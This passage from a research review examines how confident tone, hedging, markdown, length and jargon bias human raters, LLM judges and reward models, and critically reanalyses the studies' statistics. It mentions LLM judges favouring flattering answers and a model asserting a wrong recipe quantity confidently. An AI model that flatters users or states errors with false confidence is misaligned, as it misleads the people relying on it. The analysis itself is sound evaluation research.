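The hidden instructions made the models write new answers, so the content changed along with the tone. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of one model claimed to know little about it and explained ordinary gin instead. The assertive version gave a recipe with half a cup of sloes to a litre of gin. A wrong quantity in a detailed recipe may be harder to spot than a mistake in a vague description, whatever the tone.

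Refusals further complicate the comparison. They rose from 3.5% in the baseline to 24% in the cautious condition, and the researchers left them out of the main error analysis. The remaining cautious answers may have come from easier requests. They also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Including the refusals did not significantly change the conclusions, but it does not make the remaining cautious answers comparable to the baseline answers.

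The "experts" were the paper's own authors, who expected assertiveness to matter and could see each answer's tone, so they may have read the assertive answers more suspiciously. Their sample was also small. The percentages in the table come from 14 errors in 57 assertive answers, 12 in 59 baseline answers and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The gap between the crowd and the researchers was about 17 percentage points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The gap differed by only 6 points between assertive and baseline answers, which could easily be chance.

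The crowd marked errors in cautious answers about three times as often as in assertive ones. If those marks were right, the instruction to be assertive made the models far more accurate, which seems unlikely. So style probably affected the crowd's marks, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the authors' own marks. But the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from tone alone.

A cleaner test would change a few words and leave the rest of the answer alone. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with explanations in which a model justified a moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. Some explanations were sound, and others contained a planted omission, contradiction or invented detail. The researchers added hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" or confident phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt", or kept the wording neutral. Each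 of 800 people read one explanation and reported whether it contained an error.

Readers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the model's judgment and their trust in it hardly changed. Quality ratings might therefore not show the effect of tone on error reports.

These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, because the three flawed types alone averaged about 58%. Some of the drop may come from readers reporting fewer errors in sound explanations, which would be an improvement. Confident wording made readers less inclined to report errors, but we can't tell from the averages whether it made them worse at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. Park and colleagues found the largest effect for omissions, the hardest flaw to notice, so some readers probably missed real errors.

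### What readers take from a hedge

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) offers some evidence that hedging can help readers spot errors, as well as make them more suspicious overall. In this study, 210 people judged messages about where a puzzle piece should go. They rated generic messages an average of 77.6 out of 100 for correctness and hedged ones 56.1, and the hedged messages also helped them tell right placements from wrong ones. More detailed messages without hedges scored 67.3, so added detail may account for part of the drop. Another kind of hedged message lowered the ratings without a similar improvement in telling right from wrong, so the benefit seems to depend on how the hedging is done.

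People may trust a plain statement even more than an emphatic one. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), participants were given difficult geography questions. They saw the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied most on answers with no marker of certainty, less on emphatic answers, and least on hedged ones. Removing words like "definitely" would therefore not make an answer sound uncertain.

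The strength of a hedge also varies. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked speakers of seven languages what range of probabilities an expression conveyed. For English, the range averaged about 23 percentage points. Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest expressions as more confident than speakers of most other languages did, while Japanese speakers gave lower values to the strongest ones. A translated hedge may therefore be a stronger or weaker perturbation than the original.

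### Persuasive presentation before chatbots

*The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973) tested whether an impressive delivery could win good ratings for a talk with little substance. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to speak on mathematical game theory in medical education and introduced him as an authority called Dr Fox. They coached him to be lively and funny while filling the talk with invented words, contradictions and irrelevant remarks. The 55 educators and other professionals who saw the lecture, live or on video, mostly rated it favourably, and none reported noticing the hoax. The study had no comparison lecture, so it couldn't show how much the performance added to the ratings.

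*Educational Seduction* (1982), by Abrami, Leventhal and Perry, combined the results of later experiments that varied both delivery and content. Expressive delivery had a large effect on students' ratings and a small effect on their test scores, while the reverse was true of better content.

Still, an audience can rate a lecture favourably without believing it learned anything. In *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original recording to new groups of students, who also rated it favourably. When asked directly, however, the students did not believe they had learned from the lecture. They rated it favourably because they had enjoyed it. Ratings of a chatbot's overall quality could mix enjoyment with accuracy in the same way.

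Irrelevant material can also raise the ratings of a written explanation. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, with or without a logically irrelevant remark about the brain. On a scale from −3 to 3, people without training in neuroscience gave circular explanations an average of −0.73 without the remark and 0.16 with it. The remark barely raised their ratings of good explanations. It did not raise neuroscience experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

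The neuroscience remarks had also made the explanations longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2015), Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins tested length and neuroscience separately and found that each made an explanation more satisfying. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), replicated the neuroscience effect with American college students, though for good explanations as well as circular ones. Adding brain images did not increase the effect. The basic effect is therefore much better supported than Hosking and colleagues' result, but it concerns irrelevant information, not confidence.

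Experts can find polished writing clearer without finding it more credible. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026), 20 language-technology researchers compared passages from papers in their field with versions that GPT-3.5 had been told to improve. They found the polished versions clearer and more exciting. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average preference for the polished text was 0.44 for clarity but only 0.08 for trustworthiness, and the second figure could be due to chance (p = 0.054). The polishing may also have changed how certain the claims sounded, as Belem and colleagues found with paraphrases. The passages contained no planted errors, so the study can't show whether polish hides errors.

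### How much of an answer do raters read?

Raters can't catch an error in a sentence they never read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 annotators choose the more helpful of two responses. They blurred the text so that annotators had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, and recorded where the annotators spent their time.

Annotators rarely skipped the beginning of a response, but they skipped more and more words towards the end. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. They reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. Since annotators reread the rejected response less often, they had fewer chances to notice that they had misjudged it.

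This would fit Hosking and colleagues' suspicion that raters form an early impression and then judge the rest of the answer by it. An assertive opening might win a rater over before they reach a false claim in the last paragraph. But the mouse-tracking study didn't vary tone, and revealing text with a mouse is slow enough that people may skip more than they normally would. None of these studies tested the idea directly by placing the same error at the start and at the end of both confident and cautious answers.

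### How LLM judges treat hedged answers

An LLM judge processes the whole response, so skipped endings can't explain why tone affects its verdicts. Early LLM judges often marked down correct answers just because they contained a hedge. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) added epistemic markers, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" that express how certain a speaker is, to answers to factual questions. They then asked five models from 2023 and 2024 whether each answer was correct. The prompt included a reference answer, so the judge only had to compare the two.

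For correct answers that GPT-4 had written, the judges' acceptance rates were as follows:

| Judge | Plain | Confident marker | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Hedges also made most of the judges reject more of the wrong answers. Llama-3-8B correctly rejected 46.8% of them in plain wording and 87.2% with a hedge. But it also rejected about half of the correct answers when they were hedged, so the hedge had made it more likely to answer "incorrect" in general, not better at recognising errors.

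Lee and colleagues ran the same check on people and found almost no effect. Human accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. Hosking and colleagues got a different result, but their workers had to look facts up themselves, while Lee and colleagues' annotators had a reference answer. People probably rely on tone only when checking is difficult. Most of the LLM judges reacted to tone even when the reference answer was in the prompt.

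GPT-4o's pairwise choices were less sensitive to confidence and hedging. When both answers were plain, it chose the correct one 93.3% of the time. When the correct answer was hedged, that fell to 90.3% if the wrong answer had a confident marker and 88.3% if the wrong answer was plain. GPT-4o therefore chose the wrong answer over a hedged correct one slightly more often when the wrong answer was plain than when it was emphatic, which matches how people choose answers to rely on.

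Hedging could still reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger of two GPT models won 58.6% of comparisons when both answered plainly. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won 22.8%. Some penalty is reasonable, because an assistant that is unsure about everything is less useful. But the hedges were added whether or not the answers were right, so they gave the judge no information about accuracy.

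Later tests have had mixed results. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), all seven open models tested scored hedged answers to job interview questions lower than confident ones, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest gap, although Lee and colleagues had found that larger models were generally less affected. Some of the difference in scores may be due to content. One candidate's hedged answer mentions enjoying breaking down complex problems, while the confident version also claims to "apply efficient algorithms", a more specific qualification for a software job.

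Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that cues of confidence could change which summary LLM judges chose and the reasons they gave, even when the summaries were identical. Telling a judge to reason through criteria such as accuracy and completeness before deciding may not prevent this. Tapwal and colleagues warn that the judge can still use the criteria to justify a preference that came from the cue.

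Newer LLM judges usually choose the correct answer to a factual question even when the wrong one sounds more confident. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired correct answers in hesitant language with wrong answers in assertive language. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 99.0% of 500 pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. Tone therefore misled Claude Opus 4.6 in at most 1% of pairs. Without a neutrally worded version for comparison, it is impossible to tell how many of the other two judges' mistakes were due to tone.

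The questions came from TruthfulQA, a well-known test of common misconceptions published in 2022, so the judges may already have been able to answer many of them. A judge that can already answer a question has little need to rely on tone, like a person with a reference answer. Yin and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to subjective tasks such as creative writing or open-ended conversation.

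In open-ended answers, a hedge is often part of the claim, as in the example about exercise and stress. Chen and colleagues found that LLM judges often miss when such a hedge has been removed. A judge can therefore pass a test that attaches hedges at random to right and wrong answers, but still fail to detect when an answer claims more than the evidence supports.

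## Do judges penalise false answers more than badly written ones?

Judges should usually prefer good advice in broken English to fluent advice based on wrong facts, which can do harm. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether judges do this. They reported that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were short or ungrammatical. Their results partly fit that summary for the LLM judges, but not for the experts.

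Wu and Aji took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each. Six versions were about 100 words long:

- a correct answer
- an answer with one minor factual error
- an answer with several minor factual errors
- an answer with several major factual errors
- a correct answer in the style of an advanced learner of English, with two or three small slips
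- a correct answer in the style of an intermediate learner, with at least five major grammar mistakes

The other six repeated these types at about 50 words. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the errors they had asked for. In the stress example, the answer with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The intermediate learner's answer recommends exercise, meditation and healthy food, and tells the reader to "get with plenty sleep".

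The study compared every pair of versions on all 40 questions and in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 American crowd workers judged them. Another 20 people judged a sample of 200, spending about two minutes on each. Wu and Aji call them experts because they held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were strong readers of English but not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

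Each version has an Elo rating based on the verdicts. The table shows the ratings of the long answers with major factual errors ("false") and the long answers with frequent grammar mistakes ("ungrammatical"). The last three columns convert the rating gaps into expected win rates with the Elo formula.

| Judge | False | Ungrammatical | False beats ungrammatical | Correct beats false | Correct beats ungrammatical |
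|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 861 | 771 | 63% | 97% | 98% |
| Claude-1 | 979 | 904 | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Crowd | 1025 | 1015 | 51% | 59% | 61% |
| Experts | 892 | 1108 | 22% | 83% | 58% |

Both LLM judges slightly favoured the false answer over the ungrammatical one. The experts favoured the ungrammatical answer by a wide margin and hardly penalised its grammar mistakes.

GPT-4 penalised false facts and would choose the correct answer over the false one 97% of the time. But it mistakenly penalised bad grammar even more, although Wu and Aji had asked it to judge helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, not grammar. When they asked about accuracy alone, GPT-4 rated the ungrammatical answer well above the false one.

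The crowd workers' near-tie is weak evidence that they care equally about facts and grammar, because they barely distinguished between any of the versions. Their highest-rated version, the long correct answer, was only 170 points above their lowest, the short ungrammatical one, so it would beat it 73% of the time. GPT-4 rated the same two versions 900 points apart.

The experts' result is less precise than it looks in the table. They compared each pair of versions only about three times, so the 216-point gap comes mostly from how the two versions did against the other ten. Each version appeared in about 33 expert comparisons, and by a rough calculation, chance could produce a gap of around 150 points with so few. But the experts' gaps probably hadn't reached their full size, because every rating starts at 1000 and can move by at most 32 points per comparison. The preference for the ungrammatical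 answer is therefore likely to be real, but only for the long answers. Among the short ones, the experts' gap was 23 points, which chance could easily produce.

GPT-4 and Claude-1, the two judges that ranked the false answer higher, agreed with each other most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. Agreement was much lower for every other pair, with kappa between 0.08 and 0.14, including 0.08 between the crowd and the experts. Wu and Aji kept ties in these calculations, and people declared ties more often than the models did, which accounts for some of the disagreement.

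### How bad is each error?

Whether a judge penalises factual errors more than bad grammar depends on how many of each an answer contains. The intermediate learner made at least five major mistakes, while the answers with major factual errors contained about three. The advanced learner made only two or three small mistakes, and GPT-4 rated that version at 1213, which means it would beat the answer with major factual errors 88% of the time. An answer with one minor factual error would beat the advanced learner's 76% of the time. GPT-4's ratings can therefore support either conclusion, depending on which answers the researcher compares.

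Some of these preferences are reasonable. One of the minor errors in the stress example is an invented meditation teacher called John Zen. Believing he exists would do a reader little harm, and a reader could reasonably prefer that answer to one that is tiring to read. Only the comparison involving ten cups of coffee a day has a clear right answer, and the LLM judges got it wrong.

Unequal errors are an even bigger problem in a second well-known result. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. They took the answers of the best model in their test, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The loss is the percentage by which the model's score dropped:

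| Altered answers | What changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | Fewer different words throughout | 8% |
| Wrong | One important fact | 13% |
| Compressed | Comments, tips and flourishes removed throughout | 63% |
| Sarcastic | The tone of almost every line | 96% |

A model that scored 40 would drop to about 35 if its answers contained wrong facts, and to below 2 if they were sarcastic. Feuer and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are lenient about major factual errors and harsh about unconventional style.

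Their own example shows how much the changes differed in size. A user asks for help building a chatbot that answers questions from spreadsheets and PDFs, and the answer runs to several hundred words. The wrong version reverses one bullet point, so that it advises the user to format the data inconsistently, and leaves the rest correct. The sarcastic version keeps the facts but mocks the user from the first line to the last, so few people would want it. GPT-4o mini wrote it under instructions to be "as cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible" and to annoy the reader.

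The rewrites also lost content. The compressed version leaves out the names of libraries from its list of steps and no longer explains what some of the tools are for. The sarcastic version replaces an instruction about what a component should do with "Good luck with that!" Some of the 63% and 96% may therefore be a fair penalty for missing information. The judge's prompt also asked for a "conversational and friendly" tone unless the user wanted something else, so the judge was following its instructions when it marked down sarcasm.

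The bland answers don't fit the paper's title. Blandness is a flaw of style, and the judge's prompt asked for a varied vocabulary, yet it lowered the score by 8%, compared with 13% for one wrong fact. The difference may be too small to mean anything, since at a score of 40 it is two points, and the benchmark's margins of error can reach four. But it suggests that the judge was reacting to how much worse the whole answer had become, not to style as such.

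A fair comparison would need errors that do equal harm. Researchers could ask readers how much worse each edit makes an answer, then compare the judge's penalties for edits that readers consider equally bad. So far, they have mostly controlled the amount of damage within one type of error. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges across languages, has a severity setting that controls, among other things, the fraction of sentences cut from the end of an answer or the probability that sentences swap places. But cutting 30% of the sentences and swapping sentences with a probability of 30% needn't be equally harmful, so using the same setting for both doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

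Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, made five versions of each answer, ranging from a correct paraphrase to one with many factual errors. In an answer about American independence, the first false version moves the declaration from 4 July to 5 August 1776. The next also changes the year to 1781, and the last has the colonies breaking away from Spain. For 20 questions, two evaluators compared these versions blind with ones written by a human expert, and in most cases judged that both matched the intended level of error equally well.

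An ideal judge would lower its score at every step. In these 2025 experiments, LLM judges' scores tracked the decline less closely than a metric that splits the answer into claims and compares each with a reference answer. A judge that gives one score to the whole text may detect that something is wrong but not how much. That would help explain why reversing one bullet point lowered the score so little in Feuer and colleagues' test.

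### Does style determine the overall score?

Feuer and colleagues also asked their judges for separate verdicts on five criteria, followed by an overall verdict. They averaged the results of four judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The overall score correlated most strongly with style (0.999), followed by completeness (0.96), correctness (0.88), safety (0.73) and conciseness (0.11). They interpret this to mean that LLM judges give style and completeness more weight than the instructions do.

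These correlations compare the average scores of whole models, and averaging can turn a weak relationship into a nearly perfect one. Suppose that a model's style score and overall score on any single answer both equal the model's general quality plus independent noise. If general quality varies between models with variance $\sigma_q^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between the two averages over $n$ answers is

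$$r = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

With $\sigma_q^2 = 0.25$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 1$, the correlation is 0.20 for single answers and 0.99 for averages over 500. Style has no influence on the overall score in this example. The two are correlated only because both reflect how good the model is.

Averaging inflates the correlation for correctness in the same way, so it can't explain why the one for style was higher. A halo effect might explain it, with the judge's overall impression determining the style score rather than the reverse. "Style" is a vague criterion, so a judge that has already formed an opinion of an answer can easily express it again as a style score. Correctness leaves less room for this, because some facts are plainly right or wrong. The correlation for safety was lower, possibly because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores.

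Feuer and colleagues' factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o is compatible with a halo effect. Correctness, completeness and style all loaded strongly on one common factor (0.81, 0.84 and 0.81). Together with the smaller factors, these loadings imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the correctness and style verdicts. But better answers may be better in several ways. The definitions also overlapped, since the prompt counted typos and failures to follow style instructions as errors of correctness.

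Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo more directly, in 12 LLM judges that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The judges marked 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. A statistical model estimated each mark from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. If a judge's marks for one essay all differ from the estimates in the same direction, a general impression has probably influenced them. The average correlation between these differences was 0.26, and it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges.

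Six of the cheaper judges then marked each competency in a separate call, so they couldn't see their other marks. The median correlation dropped from 0.31 to 0.16, so about half of the leftover correlation seems to come from giving all the marks together, as Feuer and colleagues' judges did.

Sunkavalli compared LLM judges with trained human raters on two sets of English essays. On each set, no LLM judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. An earlier comparison across different exams had pointed the other way, so he regards the question of whether people or LLMs show more halo as unresolved.

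The halo effect makes the correlation of 0.999 poor evidence that style determines the verdict. The altered answers are better evidence because the researchers changed the tone themselves and the score fell sharply. They show that extreme rudeness can outweigh correct content, but not how much weight a judge gives to ordinary differences in style.

### Errors that judges miss

A judge can also fail to penalise a false answer because it misses the error. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* with 2,400 altered answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the original answers and put the errors into them, and graduate students checked each of its alterations. Most of the altered answers should have scored lower than the originals, but 516 contained only harmless changes. Some of these were alterations by GPT-4-Turbo that the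 students thought deserved no penalty, and others were paraphrases by Gemini 1.5 Pro, of which people checked only a sample. On average, the five LLM judges failed to react to more than half of the harmful alterations.

GPT-4-Turbo was the best judge in the study when it had no reference answer. With a simple prompt that asked for an explanation and a score, it failed to lower its score for these shares of the errors:

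| Error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Spelling | 80% |
| Grammar | 57% |
| Wrong number | 59% |
| Wrong name or place | 51% |
| Fact turned into its opposite | 46% |
| Calculation | 23% |

Across all the factual categories, the judge missed 54% of the errors. It lowered its score for factual errors slightly more often than for grammar mistakes, and much more often than for spelling mistakes, whereas *Style Over Substance* would suggest the opposite. Both results can hold, because Doddapaneni and colleagues counted how often the score fell, not how far, and the spelling and grammar mistakes they tested were in long answers to different questions. A judge might overlook a few misspellings in a long essay and still penalise a short answer in which nearly every sentence is ungrammatical.

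Noticing an error doesn't guarantee a lower score either. Some judges described the error correctly in their explanations and then gave the altered answer the same score as the original. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes detected major factual errors in a long answer and still preferred it to a short correct one. In such cases the judge can detect the error but gives it too little weight.

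GPT-4-Turbo's scores were also unstable. With the simple prompt, it lowered its score for 46% of factual errors but also changed its score for 29% of harmless edits. Adding a rubric, which describes what each score means, reduced these rates to 27% and 4%. Doddapaneni and colleagues consider the simple prompt better because it caught more errors. The rubric arguably separated errors from harmless edits better, since the gap between the two rates grew from 17 to 23 percentage points. It may have caught fewer errors partly because its scale had only three points, so the model had to either ignore a small error or lower the score by at least half the scale's range. A five-point scale improved detection slightly.

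Giving GPT-4-Turbo a reference answer helped much more. It then gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors. It also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless versions, so it had become stricter overall as well as better at detecting errors.

### Newer judges and untidy writing

Later experiments show that some LLM judges penalise bad writing even when told not to. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions, divided equally between mathematics, programming and essays. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with the phrasing of a non-native speaker. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked the originals and the altered versions from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed both models to judge content only, and not to deduct points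 for grammar, spelling, style or informal language.

The average deductions for the 20 essays were:

| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Llama's deduction for informal language was also very consistent. Its standard deviation was about 0.45 points, and the marks were whole numbers, so most of the 20 essays must have lost exactly two points. The same changes made little difference in mathematics and programming, where the only significant deduction was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

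Jadhav and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on style when quality is a matter of opinion. This seems plausible and resembles the finding that people rely on tone when an answer is hard to check. But the changes may also have damaged the essays more than the mathematics answers. An equation means the same after "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", whereas an argument can lose precision when slang replaces its careful wording. Grammar errors are the least likely of the three changes to alter the content, and they lowered scores the least. The scale's upper limit may also matter, since both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers whatever their style.

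Every answer in this experiment was correct, so it can't show whether bad writing lowers scores more than a false claim does. A very rough comparison is possible with *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, where the gap between right and wrong answers was 1.59 points on a five-point scale, or 40% of the scale's range. In the essays, judges deducted 3% to 7% of the range for grammar errors and 13% to 21% for informal language. The judges and tasks were different, but these figures give no sign that untidy writing lowers scores more than being wrong does.

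Spelling mistakes can also affect newer judges less than older ones. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* tested this by using rule-based typos with judges that had to decide which of two people a passage supported, if either. With typos in roughly a quarter of the words, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, changed its verdict on 10.7% of the passages. Of two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 1.7% and Gemma 4 12B on 1.2%. Some of GPT-5.4's changes may not be due to the typos because, unlike the other judges, it ran without settings that make verdicts exactly repeatable.

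The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Typos led Llama to switch from "neither" to one of the two people 240 times and in the other direction only twice, while GPT-5.4 made 30 and 24 of these switches. Llama tended to pick one of the people when the text was hard to read, and a judge that does this could misunderstand a badly spelled answer as well as mark it down for the spelling. But these judges did not score quality, and a model can understand a misspelled answer and still deduct points for the spelling.

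Wu and Aji made judges choose between a false answer and a badly written one, but none of these newer experiments does. On questions with checkable facts, the strongest judges of 2026 would probably choose the correct answer. They are much better at recognising errors than GPT-4 was in 2023, and a confident tone hardly ever misled Claude Opus 4.6 into choosing a wrong answer. Their choices are harder to predict for essays and advice, where they have fewer facts to check and more reason to count the writing as part of an answer's quality.

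## Which features of form sway LLM judges, and do people share those preferences?

Bullet points, extra length and technical vocabulary appear in both good and bad answers, so a judge that rewards them isn't necessarily wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared models' preferences with people's for five such features: length, structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user more than the answer requires) and vagueness (mentioning many points without saying anything specific about them).

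They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they mostly used questions from researchers about language technology, where a vague answer is plainly a flaw. GPT-4o answered the questions and then, following RATE, wrote two versions of each answer, one with the feature and one without it. In the paper's example of jargon, one version says that exercise helps to "maintain healthy blood pressure" and the other that it facilitates "hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models, three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and three people then chose between the two versions.

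This is how the reward models compared with the majority of the three people:

| Feature | Reward models chose it (skew) | People chose it (human skew) | Models and people disagreed (miscalibration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | the same | 13% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Flattery | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 41% |

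The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4% over the five features.

Structure had by far the largest skew, so it would be the worst bias in the table by the invariance standard. But reward models and people agreed more on structure than on any other feature, so by the human baseline it is hardly a bias.

Jargon is the opposite case. The reward models showed almost no overall preference, choosing the jargon version slightly less than half the time, but people chose it in only a fifth of pairs. The models and people disagreed on more than half of pairs, compared with the 48.5% expected if their choices were unrelated, so the models' choices gave no indication of when people would choose the jargon version.

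The three LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version in 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models did not show this preference for flattery, so a result for one kind of judge may not hold for the other.

How much these gaps matter depends on how firmly people held their preferences. Leaving out ties and three-way splits, the published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed in 57% of the vagueness pairs, 42% of the structure pairs, 22% of the flattery pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time, although raters could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. People may have had no firm opinion about flattery, in which case no judge could have predicted their majority verdicts much better than chance. Their preference for shorter answers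 is too large to be chance, but individual raters often preferred the longer one.

Some of the rewrites changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of added length, the longer answer recommends jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. The short answer has neither detail, so a model that prefers the longer one may be responding to the added information rather than the length. The example of a vague answer is a series of points with headings, so a judge might have chosen it for its structure. The human verdicts on vagueness are also less independent than the others. Those questions required specialist knowledge, so the researchers judged the pairs themselves, and they already regarded vagueness as a flaw.

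### Did the reward models learn these preferences from their training data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the preferences to the labels that reward models learn from. All four of their reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of labeled answer pairs. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, the structured answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. Answers with jargon were preferred 54.4% of the time over answers without it. A reward model could therefore do better in training by learning to favor structured answers, whether or not structure was the reason they were preferred.

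In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers suggest that reward models turn slight imbalances in the training data into strong preferences.

The two correlations confirm that reward models favor these features more than people do. They don't show where the preference came from, because they were measured on the rewritten pairs, which weren't part of the models' original training. The 65.5% figure does describe the training data, but the structured answers there may also have been more complete or more accurate. If so, the raters were right to choose them and may not have cared about structure at all.

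The imbalances also don't predict where the reward models go wrong. The imbalance was much larger for structure than for jargon, yet the models matched people on structure and did badly on jargon.

A direct test would be to train otherwise identical reward models on data with and without the imbalance. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead retrained their models on counterexamples, which reduced the skews. This shows that training data can change such preferences, but it doesn't show that the original imbalance created them. Their account also doesn't cover the three LLM judges, which are proprietary models whose training data outsiders can't inspect.

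### The same content with and without markdown

Chatbots format their answers in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and bullet points. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested whether LLM judges prefer markdown to plain prose when the content is the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in both styles, and five LLM judges compared the two versions in both orders. The style score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so it runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no preference. Without ties, a score of +0.76 means the judge chose markdown 88% of the time.

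A similar score measures the preference for the longer of two answers. For 30 of the markdown pairs, two people also chose the version they would rather read and use.

| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for length | Chose markdown in the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
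| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| Two people | | | 57% |

All five judges favored markdown least in creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 was neutral and GPT-4o preferred plain prose (−0.45). In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. If so, part of the preference is reasonable, although Soumik generally treats it as bias.

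The case for calling the LLM judges' preference for markdown a bias rests on the choices of two people, one of whom was Soumik. Together they chose markdown in 57% of pairs, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so they may have had no preference. One chose it in 63% of pairs and the other in 50%, and they agreed with each other in 53%, close to chance. A third person picked the first answer all 30 times, and Soumik excluded those responses.

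Even if the true figure for these two readers were 70%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% would be well above it. The 16-point gap for Llama 3.3 70B could be due to chance. Llama's preference was also stronger on these 30 pairs than expected from its score of +0.40, possibly because the comparison used only verdicts in which the markdown version came first. The margin of error covers only chance variation in 60 verdicts and doesn't account for how typical two people are of readers in general.

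### Why did people favour structure in one study and barely in the other?

People chose the structured version in about 90% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, but the markdown version in only 57% of Soumik's. Part of this difference comes from how the two studies count votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report the majority choice of three people, which exaggerates a preference that most people share, while Soumik reports individual votes. If each person chose the structured version 80% of the time, the majority would choose it about 90% of the time. A fair comparison is therefore between about 80% and 57%, which is still a wide gap.

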